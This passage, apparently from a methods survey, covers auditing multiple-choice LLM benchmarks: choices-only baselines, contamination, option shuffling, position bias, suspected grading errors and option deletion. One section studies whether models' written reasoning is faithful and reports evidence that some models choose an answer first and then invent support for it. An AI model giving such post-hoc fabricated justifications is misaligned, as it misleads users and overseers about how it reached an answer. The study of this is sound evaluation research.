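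The untouched MMLU subjects are also a problem for the conclusion. Their accuracy rose by 8.8 points, more than a quarter of the 32.3-point rise in the trained subjects, and memory can't explain this unless the subjects share items. Some of the rise may be practice with the format, but LLaMA-2 probably also learned how MMLU's keys tend to differ from its distractors. The resulting accuracy of 36.5% is close to the 39% that Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached on MMLU after training on separate items. On CMMLU, the untouched subjects rose by only 2.4 points, so memory explains nearly all of the gain from training there.

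Cao and colleagues offer two other pieces of evidence, both weaker. The LLaMA-3 models did much better on English benchmarks than on Chinese ones when given only the options, which might reflect contamination, or might reflect that a model trained mostly on English knows more about which English statements are true. They also built a contamination detector, which flags an item if a model gets it right without the question in at least two of four shuffled orders. They use the same rule to prune benchmarks. The detector did well at telling 5,000 HellaSwag items that a model had trained on from 5,000 MMLU items that it hadn't, but it could also have done well if the model had only learned HellaSwag's style. Using HellaSwag items held back from training as the clean set would have distinguished memory of the items from familiarity with the style.

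The evidence against memorization isn't conclusive either. *BenchMarker* includes a web search for each item, which found 47% of a TruthfulQA sample online and none of a HellaSwag sample, even though HellaSwag's options reveal so much about the answers. That would be strong evidence if the search were thorough, but it missed many items that human annotators found with ordinary search engines, and it may well miss items stored in downloadable data files. Piercy and colleagues decided not to claim memorization in their video benchmarks without conclusive proof, which seems the right policy for most audits.

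New items that the same question writers produced after the model's training data ended would provide better evidence. If a model's choices-only accuracy is much higher on the old items than on the new ones, the difference is probably due to memory.

### What models write when the question is missing

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, so an auditor can read their stated route to the correct answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 replies that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B gave to ARC items when shown only the answer choices. One of the three researchers sorted the strategies into types, and a second independently labeled 20 of the replies, with 93% agreement.

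Some strategies were plainly shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, rejected false options (spiders don't eat grass), described what several options had in common, or tried to guess the question. Replies that used shallow cues were more likely to be wrong on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU.

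When the models guessed the question, they often got it right. On ARC, the guess meant the same as the real question in 83% of the replies that reached the correct answer and in 9% of those that didn't. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. Newer models are probably much better at this than LLaMA-2, but its 42% isn't directly comparable because it had to guess a question for every item, while guessing was optional for the newer models.

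A gap like the one between 83% and 9% would appear even if the model chose its answer first and then wrote a question to fit it. If it chose a distractor, its question could not be the real one, which has a different answer. If it chose the key, through a cue, memory or luck, it would have a fair chance of writing the real question. So we can't tell from the percentages whether the model legitimately inferred the question and used it to find the answer.

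Skill and shortcut are also hard to tell apart. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger consider it less problematic when a model notices that three options are non-renewable resources. Their example of a shallow strategy comes from an item that asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Gemini correctly picked the car engine, but because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. In both strategies, the model groups the options and looks for an exception. The replacement is a good illustration of how to use such replies, but it's a single item.

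Whether an inference is legitimate depends on what the benchmark is for. A science test should measure knowledge such as the fact that spiders don't eat grass, but the answers on a reading test are supposed to come from a passage. In *No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, closed models were given only the options from five reading-comprehension benchmarks and beat the majority baseline on all five. Two explicit strategies, eliminating options one at a time and imagining a passage that would justify an option, gave about the same accuracy. The paper interprets this as a sign of genuine reasoning.

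Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a model used one of these strategies, since two methods can score the same on different items. In the 2024 study, the plain choices-only prompt and the question-guessing prompt had similar accuracy, but their agreement on which items they got right averaged 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with excellent reasoning, picking the most plausible answer without seeing the question or the passage doesn't demonstrate reading comprehension.

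### Whether the written reasoning is evidence

A model's explanation of how it chose an answer may be inaccurate. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran three checks for this, and the models passed all of them.

In the first check, the models usually gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. In the second, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning alone which option a model had picked, with over 90% accuracy. A model that decided first and made up a justification afterwards would easily pass both checks. For the third, the researchers tampered with the options of 42 ARC items, for example by duplicating the correct answer or making it factually false. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the tampering. This check is more informative, but the changes were blatant, so it doesn't show whether a model would mention choosing an option because it was the longest.

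There is direct evidence that some models choose an answer before they reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five small models just before the models began to reason. In 14 of 20 combinations of model and task, the classifier predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. The classifiers did worse on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the models more. When the researchers pushed the activations toward the opposite answer, the models often switched to it and made up support for it, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

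These models had at most 9 billion parameters and saw the question with only two options. The same push rarely changed a reasoning model's answers. So the result may not carry over to a large model guessing from four options, but it does make an invented justification a realistic possibility. Written reasoning can also fail to support any answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) prints a reply that first recommends a measurement that isn't among the choices, then picks an option without giving a reason.

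Studies disagree about how much reasoning helps models answer from the options alone. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger compared the same model with reasoning on and off, turning it on raised choices-only accuracy in fewer than half of the comparisons. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found that reasoning models did far better than other models on options alone. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per item. But those models also differ from the others in knowledge and training. Comparisons within one model are therefore better evidence about the effect of written reasoning, and they suggest that models can often find the correct option without it.

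Balepur, Desai and Rudinger call the replies "soft evidence", which seems about right. If a reply mentions a kitchen theme, an auditor can remove that specific cue and retest the item, but a reply that reconstructs the question is a poor reason to declare the item sound.

### BenchMarker's rule

*BenchMarker* turns question guessing into a rule for sorting items. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) answer from the options and then guess the original question. Another model judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. By majority vote, an item has a shortcut if

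- the models pick the key from the options alone, and
- the question they infer differs from the real one.

In one example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it's the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might infer that the other three are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question.

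The rule changes the results a lot. On TruthfulQA, the models solved 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. The share counted as having one was 12% on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag. When GPT-5 judged whether two questions matched, it agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 test items. This validates the comparison of questions, but not the assumption that a matching question means there was no shortcut.

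That assumption looks weakest for TruthfulQA. Turner and Kurzeja's rules picked the correct answer for most items in their sample of the original version, and those cues are still there when a model can also guess the question. TruthfulQA's questions are often easy to guess. For example, several answers about what "Puff the Magic Dragon" means make the question fairly obvious. The 6% therefore measures how often the models solved an item without recovering its question, not the share of items with a usable cue.

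The rule can err in the other direction too. A model that rejects three options because it knows they are false may never guess the exact question, and the item then counts as having a shortcut, even if that knowledge is what it tests. Luck adds more false alarms. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two of them will pick the key with probability

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64 ≈ 16%

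and a guesser's idea of the question will rarely match the real one. MMLU's 12% is therefore no higher than luck alone could produce. HellaSwag's 31% clearly is. Requiring the models to find the key in several option orders would remove most of the lucky hits.

An auditor can still use the rule to decide which items to read first. Items that fail it are good candidates for containing a cue. Items that pass still need separate checks for cues such as an option that is the odd one out, and for contamination, because a model that has memorized an item may reproduce its question perfectly.

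### When the model can see the question

Published scores come from models that are shown the question, and a model that can use a shortcut may not need it when it can answer the question.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on natural language inference. They trained one model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on complete examples, which scored 91%. Then they chose examples whose label a simple model could predict, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara.

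A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answers on the 300 edited SNLI examples and get them wrong. The full model averaged about 73% on them, so it was clearly using the premise. It did worst, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The drop from 91% may mean that the cues still sometimes misled it, or just that the edited examples were harder. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success on partial input is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a model ignores the rest of the input.

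Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by swapping in a premise from a random other example. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that still answers "entailment" or "contradiction" isn't using the premise. Across ten datasets, they found that models sometimes rely on partial input, depending mainly on the data. GPT-3 relied on it more when given more worked examples, even though its test accuracy rose. This method is hard to apply to multiple choice. Most items have no "none of these" option, so a model given an unrelated question has to choose based on the options alone, whether or not it uses the real question.

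A contrast set avoids this problem. It pairs items that have the same options but different questions and answers. If the options are "the sun" and "the rain", the answer to one question is the sun and the answer to the other is the rain. A model that looks only at the options gives the same answer to both, so it gets one right and scores 50%.

Writing such pairs by hand takes a lot of work. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, found them in existing benchmarks. They linked two items whenever the key of each meant nearly the same as a distractor of the other. The two keys then became the options for both questions. From 7,611 commonsense and science items, they selected the largest set of pairs in which no question appeared twice, for a total of 820 questions. Because both options come from keys, this also removes most differences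 in style between keys and distractors.

They ranked 12 models on the original items and again on the contrast set, with the questions visible both times. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Of the 66 pairs of models, about four changed order with five examples and about three with ten, so no model owed its rank mainly to the options.

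That is good evidence about ranks but not about scores. If the shortcut had added ten points to every model's score, the rankings would be the same without it. Higher-ranked models also tended to have higher choices-only accuracy, so removing the shortcut might barely change the order even if every model used it. The contrast set can rule out reliance on the options, but it can't rule out contamination, because its questions and answers come from the original benchmarks and a model that had memorized them would do well on it too.

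An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can test it more directly by moving the cue and leaving everything else alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It edits the record of the agent's work so that a cue moves but the error stays, and any change in the verdict must then come from the cue. In a multiple-choice item, an auditor could remove the hedging words from the correct option and add similar ones to a distractor, without changing which option is correct. If the model's answers change with the hedging words while the question is visible, the model is using them.

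*BenchMarker* gives a rough indication of how much shortcuts help current models. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models that could see the question averaged 73% on items flagged for shortcuts and 77% on the rest. If the shortcuts helped much, scores should be higher on the flagged items. But those items may be harder in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a contrast set or a moved cue.

A benchmark can contain shallow cues even when a choices-only model scores at chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together determine the label but neither does alone. A model that sees only one sentence can't use this cue, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either. Similarly, when the correct option repeats an unusual word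 from the question, a model can use the overlap only if it sees both.

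## Shuffling the options

Shuffling changes the order of an item's options without changing the wording, so it is the easiest repair. It can stop a model from gaining points by favoring one position, but it doesn't remove cues in the wording.

### Ways to shuffle

The main procedures differ in how often the model has to answer each item.

| Procedure | Runs per four-option item | What it estimates |
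|---|---|---|
| One random order per item | 1 | The benchmark's accuracy, averaged over orders |
| All rotations | 4 | The same average, with every option in every slot once |
| Key in each slot in turn | 4 | Accuracy for each position of the key |
| All orders | 24 | Each item's exact average over orders |
| Circular scoring | 4 | The share of items answered correctly in every rotation |

One random order per item is enough to make a published score fair, because a preference for one position then neither raises nor lowers the score on average. The auditor should save the orders and use the same ones for every model, so that no model gets a more favorable set. Grouping the results by the position of the correct answer gives a rough estimate of position bias, but it compares different items.

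Rotation turns the order 1234 into 2341, 3412 and 4123, so each of an item's options appears exactly once in each position across the four orders. But neighboring options mostly stay together. Option 3, for example, directly follows option 2 in three of the four orders. If a model's response to an option depends on the option before it, rotation won't average out that effect.

The auditor places the key in each slot in turn and keeps the distractors in their printed order. This spreads the distractors unevenly across the slots, because the first distractor occupies the first slot in three of the four runs. The unevenness is not a problem for measuring how accuracy depends on the key's position, but rotation is better for finding out which distractor a model tends to choose.

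Running all k! orders removes every order effect, but the number of calls rises quickly with k. UA-JudgeExam would need 287,760 calls per model, compared with 47,960 for the rotations, and an item with ten options has more than 3.6 million orders. A random sample of orders is nearly always enough.

Circular scoring uses the same runs as rotation but counts an item only if the model picks the key in all of them. A model that guesses at random on each run passes a four-option item with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, and a model that always answers A never passes. But a model that picks the same option text in every run, for reasons unrelated to the answer, still passes a quarter of the items. Circular scoring also doesn't protect against textual cues, since a model that always picks the longest option passes every item whose key is the longest. The score is useful for measuring consistency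 but isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy, because a model that gets each of four runs right 90% of the time, independently of the others, has a circular score of 66%.

### What shuffling cancels

Suppose a model picks slot s with probability p_s, whatever the options say. When the key is in slot s, the model is right with probability p_s. If a_s is its accuracy with the key in slot s, then

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k = 1

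and the mean of the k accuracies is 1/k, however lopsided the preference. A model that always answers A scores 100% with the key at A and 0% with the key anywhere else, which averages 25% over four slots. The preference may even differ from item to item, because the sum is 1 for each item separately. If the mean is above 1/k by more than sampling error, the model must be using the content of the options, or of the question if it can see it.

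This proof assumes that the model chooses an option every time, since refusals lower the sum. It also assumes that the slot preferences stay the same when the key moves, so nothing else in the prompt may move with it.

A model can read the text of the options and still have accuracies that sum to about 1. This happens, for example, if it always picks the option that comes first alphabetically and alphabetical order is unrelated to the answer.

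In a fixed printed order, the score that a slot preference earns depends on where the keys are. If g_s is the share of keys in slot s, a model that ignores the text scores

p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_k g_k

on average. Random shuffling makes every g_s equal to 1/k in expectation, which brings the total back to 1/k.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, shows why this matters. Ovcharov gave it the options without the questions, in printed order, for the 8,128 UA-JudgeExam items left after filtering. It scored 29.2%, with a confidence interval of 28.2% to 30.2%, so it seemed to be finding answers in the options. But it answered A on 92% of the items, C on 7% and D on 1%. The keys in this set were at A in 29.0% of items, at C in 24.1% and at D in 22.3%, so the preference alone earns about

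0.92 × 0.290 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 28.6%

or 28.7% with unrounded shares. Only 0.5 points are left for reading the options, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.9. Ovcharov found this by subtracting the value of the slot preference from the score. With a random order, there would have been nothing to subtract.

An uneven answer key can also lower a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked D on 42% of the same items, but D was the correct answer least often, so this preference would earn only 23.8% by itself. Mistral's Pixtral Large picked B on 46%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro picked it on 59%. The least and most favorable preferences differed by about 5 points, enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

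For three models, Ovcharov also placed the key in each slot in turn, using 400 of the filtered items and again hiding the questions.

| Model | Gap between best and worst slot | Sum of the four accuracies | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9% to 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5% to 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1% to 54.2% |

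Sonnet was right on 12.2% of the items when the key was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. Most of that gap comes from its preference for the last slot, which it picked 45.0% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the first. But its accuracy was higher than its pick rate in every slot, so it was also using the text. Nova Pro had a clear slot preference and did not measurably use the text. GPT-5.6 had almost no slot preference and found the key about half the time wherever it was. Three models are too few to establish a general relation between position bias and the use of textual cues, but they show that a model can have either without the other.

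The Sonnet result also shows how strict scoring can mislead. If an item had counted only when Sonnet got it right in all four placements, the score could not have exceeded 12.2%. Someone used to a chance level of 25% might then have concluded that the options contained no clues to the answer.

Each model's mean choices-only score over the four placements was within 2.2 points of its score on the same 400 items in printed order, and Sonnet's mean was slightly higher. Cao and colleagues also found almost no change on ARC after shuffling. Shuffling therefore corrects Llama 3.1 8B's apparent leak but not GPT-5.6's real one.

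Models may favor an option because of its position or because of its letter. Chujie Zheng and colleagues traced the bias mainly to the letters, finding that models give extra probability to certain labels. Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones and then with digits, but neither change removed the bias. Sonnet picked the first slot 9% to 10% of the time under all three sets of labels, which suggests that it avoids the position itself. How often it picked the last slot did depend on the labels, ranging from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters.

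### How large position bias is now

Position bias is usually much smaller when models can see the question. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer in the same slot for all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, then repeated this for the other three slots. The table gives the difference, in points, between each model's best and worst slot. The models either answered directly or were told to think step by step, with no worked examples or with five. No model had a built-in reasoning mode turned on.

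| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
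| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model clearly has more than the rest, but above 8 billion parameters the pattern is weak. When answering directly without examples, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Thinking step by step had a more consistent effect than model size. Without examples, it lowered the average gap from 8.0 to 3.5 points and reduced the gap for six of the eight models.

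The worked examples widened the gap for some models, most of all for Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues suspect that the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed and that the models picked up the imbalance. An auditor who sees a large position bias should therefore rerun the test without examples before attributing the bias to the model.

The gaps were often larger in other languages, even with step-by-step thinking. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's was 3.4 or below in all five languages tested. The non-English tests used only 25 questions per subject, so a difference of a point or two between languages could be sampling error, but a gap of 20 points is too large for that. Shuffling is therefore more important for a benchmark in Ukrainian or Arabic than one would expect from the English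 results.

Li and colleagues also describe models with a built-in reasoning mode as nearly immune to position bias, based on two DeepSeek models. Reasoning reduced the gap for V3.2, while V4 had little gap to begin with and became slightly less accurate overall. In the choices-only test on UA-JudgeExam, however, DeepSeek R1 wrote an average of 1,363 tokens per item and still picked D 35% of the time and A only 12%, although A was the most common position for the correct answer. Long reasoning evidently doesn't remove a position preference when the model has little to reason about. Comparing results with reasoning on and off also can't show whether the bias starts to grow again as reasoning gets longer. Testing that would require running the same model with several different limits on its reasoning.

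*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) also tested reasoning models, using 1,037 past questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Eight models answered each question twice, once with the five answer options in their original order and once with them shuffled. No model's accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points. For the six stronger models, between 0.5% (GPT-5) and 6.2% (QwQ-32B) of the answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. For two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the shares were 30% and 25%.

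Ku interprets the small models' changes as randomness, because about as many items went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is weak evidence, since position bias would produce the same pattern if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters before and after the shuffle. A model that prefers A would then gain about as many items as it lost. Two other results from the study support Ku's interpretation better. The models chose all five letters about equally often, which they wouldn't have done if they strongly preferred one position. And when Ku asked each question five times without changing the order, the small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of the items, so many of their answers would have changed without any shuffling. Auditors should always repeat the questions in the original order as well, because otherwise they can't separate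 the effect of shuffling from ordinary instability.

The strong models answered 93% to 99% of the LSAT questions correctly, so position could have had little effect on their scores. A model that can answer a question will usually pick the correct option wherever it appears, so position mostly affects questions the model can't answer reliably. This probably explains why Sonnet's gap was 53 points without the questions, while most models in the MMLU study had gaps below 10 points with them. Shuffling therefore matters most for choices-only tests and for benchmarks on which current models score poorly.

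### Two collapses that may be grading errors

A few studies report that shuffling the options sharply lowers a model's score. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options in 200 items from each of three medical benchmarks and gave the items to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its accuracy fell by 27 to 45 points. They take this as a sign that the model depends heavily on the position of the options.

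A simple preference for one slot can't explain the drop. If the keys are reasonably spread out, that preference would earn only about 25% in the original order too, but GPT-4o-mini scored 70% to 86%. The model could have memorized which letter goes with which question and repeated it after the shuffle, which could explain a large drop. A grading mistake could also explain one, because the letter of the key has to change when the options move, and Xu and colleagues don't describe how they did this.

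Suppose the model ignores the order of the options and picks the same text after shuffling as before. If the grader still uses the old answer letter, the chosen text has that letter one time in four, whether the text is right or wrong. The model would then score about 25% on every four-option benchmark.

A subtler mistake is to apply the new order backwards. A list such as (3, 1, 4, 2) can mean that the first slot receives option 3, or that option 1 goes to the third slot. A program that uses one meaning to move the options and the other to move the key will mark the wrong slot as correct whenever the two disagree. With four options in random order, the two meanings put the key in the same place half the time. A correct choice then gets credit with probability 1/2, and a wrong choice with probability 1/6. A model with true accuracy a would appear to score

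a/2 + (1 − a)/6

| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled | Predicted, old letter kept | Predicted, order applied backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.5% | 32.0% | 25% | 42% |
| MedMCQA | 69.5% | 42.5% | 25% | 40% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 86.0% | 41.0% | 25% | 45% |

With 200 items, sampling error is about 6 or 7 points either way. Keeping the old letter doesn't fit the results on MedMCQA and MMLU, and applying the order backwards fits those two but misses MedQA by 10 points, so neither mistake alone explains all three results. Xu and colleagues also report that the model chose the same text in both orders between 28.5% and 46.5% of the time, but a mapping error would distort those figures too.

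The saved answers could show whether the low score comes from a grading error or from the model's sensitivity to option order. Of the 24 possible orders of four options, 10 restore the original order when applied twice, such as one that only swaps the first two options. For items shuffled in these ways, the answer key ends up in the right place even if the grading code moved it backwards. If accuracy on these items is close to the original score, the grading is at fault, but if it is as low as on the other items, the model is sensitive to the order. Until someone checks this, the result shouldn't count as evidence about the size of position bias, especially since it is so far from what Li and colleagues and Ku found.

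*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) reports a similar collapse. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6% on MMLU, 67.1% with the option labels hidden, 64.6% with the options shuffled, and 23.8% with both changes at once. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer use its shortcuts. However, each change alone lowered the score by at most 3 points, so it would be strange for both together to lower it by 44, and 23.8% is very close to the 25% expected if the answer key isn't updated after shuffling. Their own evaluation method also hides the labels and moves the options, and under it Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 398 of 500 commonsense questions correctly in all five repetitions. That is a stronger model on a different benchmark, but the result shows that a model can cope with both changes.

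Auditors can avoid these errors by storing the key as text and looking up its letter after each shuffle. They can also run a fake model that always returns the letter of the key's text, which should score 100% in every order.

### Items and prompts that shuffling breaks

Shuffling makes some items nonsensical, for example by moving "all of the above" to the first slot. The auditor can keep that option last, which preserves the original wording, or reword it as "all of these answers". Rewording is usually better, because keeping the option last means the correct answer can't appear in every slot in these items, so a model's bias toward certain slots no longer cancels out.

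Options that name other options are worse, because shuffling can silently change which answer is correct. If the key is "both A and C", those letters may point to two false statements after shuffling. A search for single capital letters inside the options will find most of these items. The shuffling program then has to update the letters in both the options and any worked solution that refers to them.

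Whether to shuffle numeric options is a matter of judgment, because exam writers often list them in ascending order and a list such as 15, 5, 20, 10 is slightly harder to read. An auditor who wants to keep the list sorted can test it in both ascending and descending order. With four options, this moves a correct answer from the second slot to the third but never to the first or last, so it balances the positions less well than rotation. Shuffling also can't remove a cue in the numbers themselves. If writers tend to include values both below and above the correct one, a model can pick a middle value whatever the order.

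Worked examples in the prompt can create a shortcut that the benchmark itself doesn't have. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) demonstrates this with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also random words, and one is labeled correct at random, so knowledge can't raise a model's accuracy above 25%.

Thirteen open models answered these questions after seeing five solved examples. With the options in their original random order, the models scored about 25%. When Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answer to the same slot in every test question and example, some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS-20B referred openly to the answers of the earlier questions in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't mention them but still consistently scored above 50%.

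These scores don't measure a built-in preference for a slot, because the models were following a pattern that the experimenters had put in the examples. The second condition of the proof fails here because the examples moved with the key, which changed the models' slot preferences. A model that scores 95% in each of the four placements has accuracies that sum to 3.8, which would normally be overwhelming evidence that it was using the text.

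When auditors move the key, they should leave the examples as they are, spread the examples' answers evenly over the letters, or use no examples. Random-word items are also a good test of the whole evaluation program. With 1,000 of them, a score outside roughly 22% to 28% suggests that something other than the content is revealing the answer. Nowak and colleagues released the code that generates the questions, rather than a fixed set that someone could train a model on.

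### Replacing the letters

Nowak and colleagues propose labeling every option with a dash instead of a letter and having the model write out the full text of its answer. A small language model then compares this text with the options and selects the most similar one. In their timing test, the procedure took about 3% longer than ordinary scoring.

On NonsenseQA, eight of the thirteen models then averaged about 25%, even when the correct answers in the examples were all in the same position. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B stayed well above 25%. Writing out the answer helped more than removing the letters, probably because a run of examples that all end in "C" is easier to continue than a run of different phrases.

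On five real benchmarks, the new procedure reduced the variance of accuracy across placements of the key to about a third. Much of this reduction may come from suppressing a pattern that the experiment had created, because the examples moved with the key on four of the five. On GPQA, the only one where the examples stayed fixed, the variance fell to about half. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the variance hardly changed on average. Many models did best on MMLU-Pro in its original order under either procedure. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to reliance on position, but models that had seen the items in that order during training would show the same pattern.

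Uniform labels are worth considering when the worked examples can't be balanced. Because the options still appear in some order, they need to be shuffled, and any cues in their wording remain.

### Correcting the scores or the model's choices

Other methods try to cancel position bias without asking every question in every order. The simplest is a majority vote. Jeong and colleagues, for example, shuffled the options ten times and took the option text chosen most often as the model's answer. This gives a more stable answer, but a vote can be right more often than a single response, so scores with and without voting are not comparable.

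PriDe needs far fewer runs. It uses a small part of the benchmark, such as 5%, to estimate how much probability a model gives to each letter regardless of content, then corrects the model's probabilities on the remaining items. Suppose a model gives A 40% and B 35% on some item, and its general preference is 40% for A and 20% for B. Dividing each probability by the preference gives 1.0 for A and 1.75 for B, so B becomes the answer. The method needs access to the model's probabilities and assumes that the preference is about the same on every item.

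Jeong and colleagues' own method, SCOPE, puts the key more often in the slots that a model dislikes. It first sends the model thousands of empty questions with random letters as options, to estimate its preference p_s for each slot. It then places the key in slot s with a probability proportional to 1/p_s. A model that ignores the text has an expected score of

k / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_k)

which is never above 1/k. Jeong and colleagues present this as a guarantee that slot preferences can't inflate a score. That is correct, but the formula equals 1/k only if the model has no preference. With Sonnet 4.6's choices on UA-JudgeExam (8%, 20%, 30% and 42%), it gives 17%. Uniform shuffling gives every such model exactly 25% on average. SCOPE therefore replaces an advantage for some models with a handicap that grows with their position bias, and each model faces a different arrangement of the same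 benchmark. That makes it a poor choice for comparing models.

SCOPE also moves the distractor most similar to the key away from it. In a four-option item with the key in the first slot, this distractor goes to the last slot about two-thirds of the time. In a preliminary test on Claude 3 Haiku, separating the two made the model less likely to choose the similar distractor but left its accuracy almost unchanged. But two similar options at opposite ends of the list become a hint that one of them is correct, and a model trained on items arranged this way could learn to use that hint.

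Questions with several correct answers need a different correction, because the model also has to decide how many options to choose. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 such questions, and the best one selected exactly the right set only 41.8% of the time. The paper's method, Choice Funnel, selects options one at a time while correcting for the model's preference for certain labels, and adjusts the threshold for stopping. It improved the share of exactly correct sets by up to 29% over competing methods. Shuffling could have dealt with this preference, but not with the models' other main error, choosing too few options.

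## Deleting options from a question

Deleting an option changes which texts a model can compare, whereas shuffling leaves the item's wording alone. The three common ways to delete options have quite different effects.

| Operation | Removes | Leaves | Creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete distractors at random | Patterns across several options, if few enough remain | The key's own style and length, and any memory of its text | A higher chance level |
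| Delete the distractors nobody picks | Absurd options that are easy to reject | Differences between the key and the better distractors | A higher chance level on paper, though guessing gets hardly any easier |
| Replace the key with "none of the others" | Cues in the key's wording, and the use of any memory of its text | Faults in the distractors | A new cue if "none" is right too often, and a new difficulty |

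Randomly deleting options removes an odd-one-out pattern only when two options remain. In the item about the town square, fireworks is still the odd one out among bicycles, scooters and fireworks. Even with two options, a cue in the correct option itself survives, as negation does in the two-option version of TruthfulQA. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) uses random deletion to make training items with two to ten options.

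Deleting the weakest distractors works for items with absurd options, but it doesn't add good distractors. The item about the late train had three absurd distractors, so deleting them would leave only the correct answer.

Replacing the correct option is the most drastic change. The model can no longer identify it by its length, hedging or familiarity, and has to rule out all the others instead. Absurd distractors therefore help the model as much as before.

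After deleting any options, the auditor has to reletter and reshuffle the rest, and check for options such as "both A and C" that refer to a deleted one.

### Correcting for chance

Deleting distractors raises the chance level, so scores from before and after need the same correction as the scores of the options-only classifiers. For an accuracy a on items with k options, it is

(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

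*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses the correction for guessing under the name Cohen's kappa. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses uniformly among all k options.

A hypothetical model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing. If it guesses uniformly on the rest, the correction recovers the 60% whatever the number of options. If it instead rejects each distractor in those questions with probability 1/2 and guesses among the options that are left, it gets them right with probability 2(1 − 2^(−k))/k, where k is the number of options. This is 75% with two options, 47% with four and 20% with ten.

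| Options | Knows or guesses: score | Corrected | Partial elimination: score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 79% | 72% |
| 10 | 64% | 60% | 68% | 64% |

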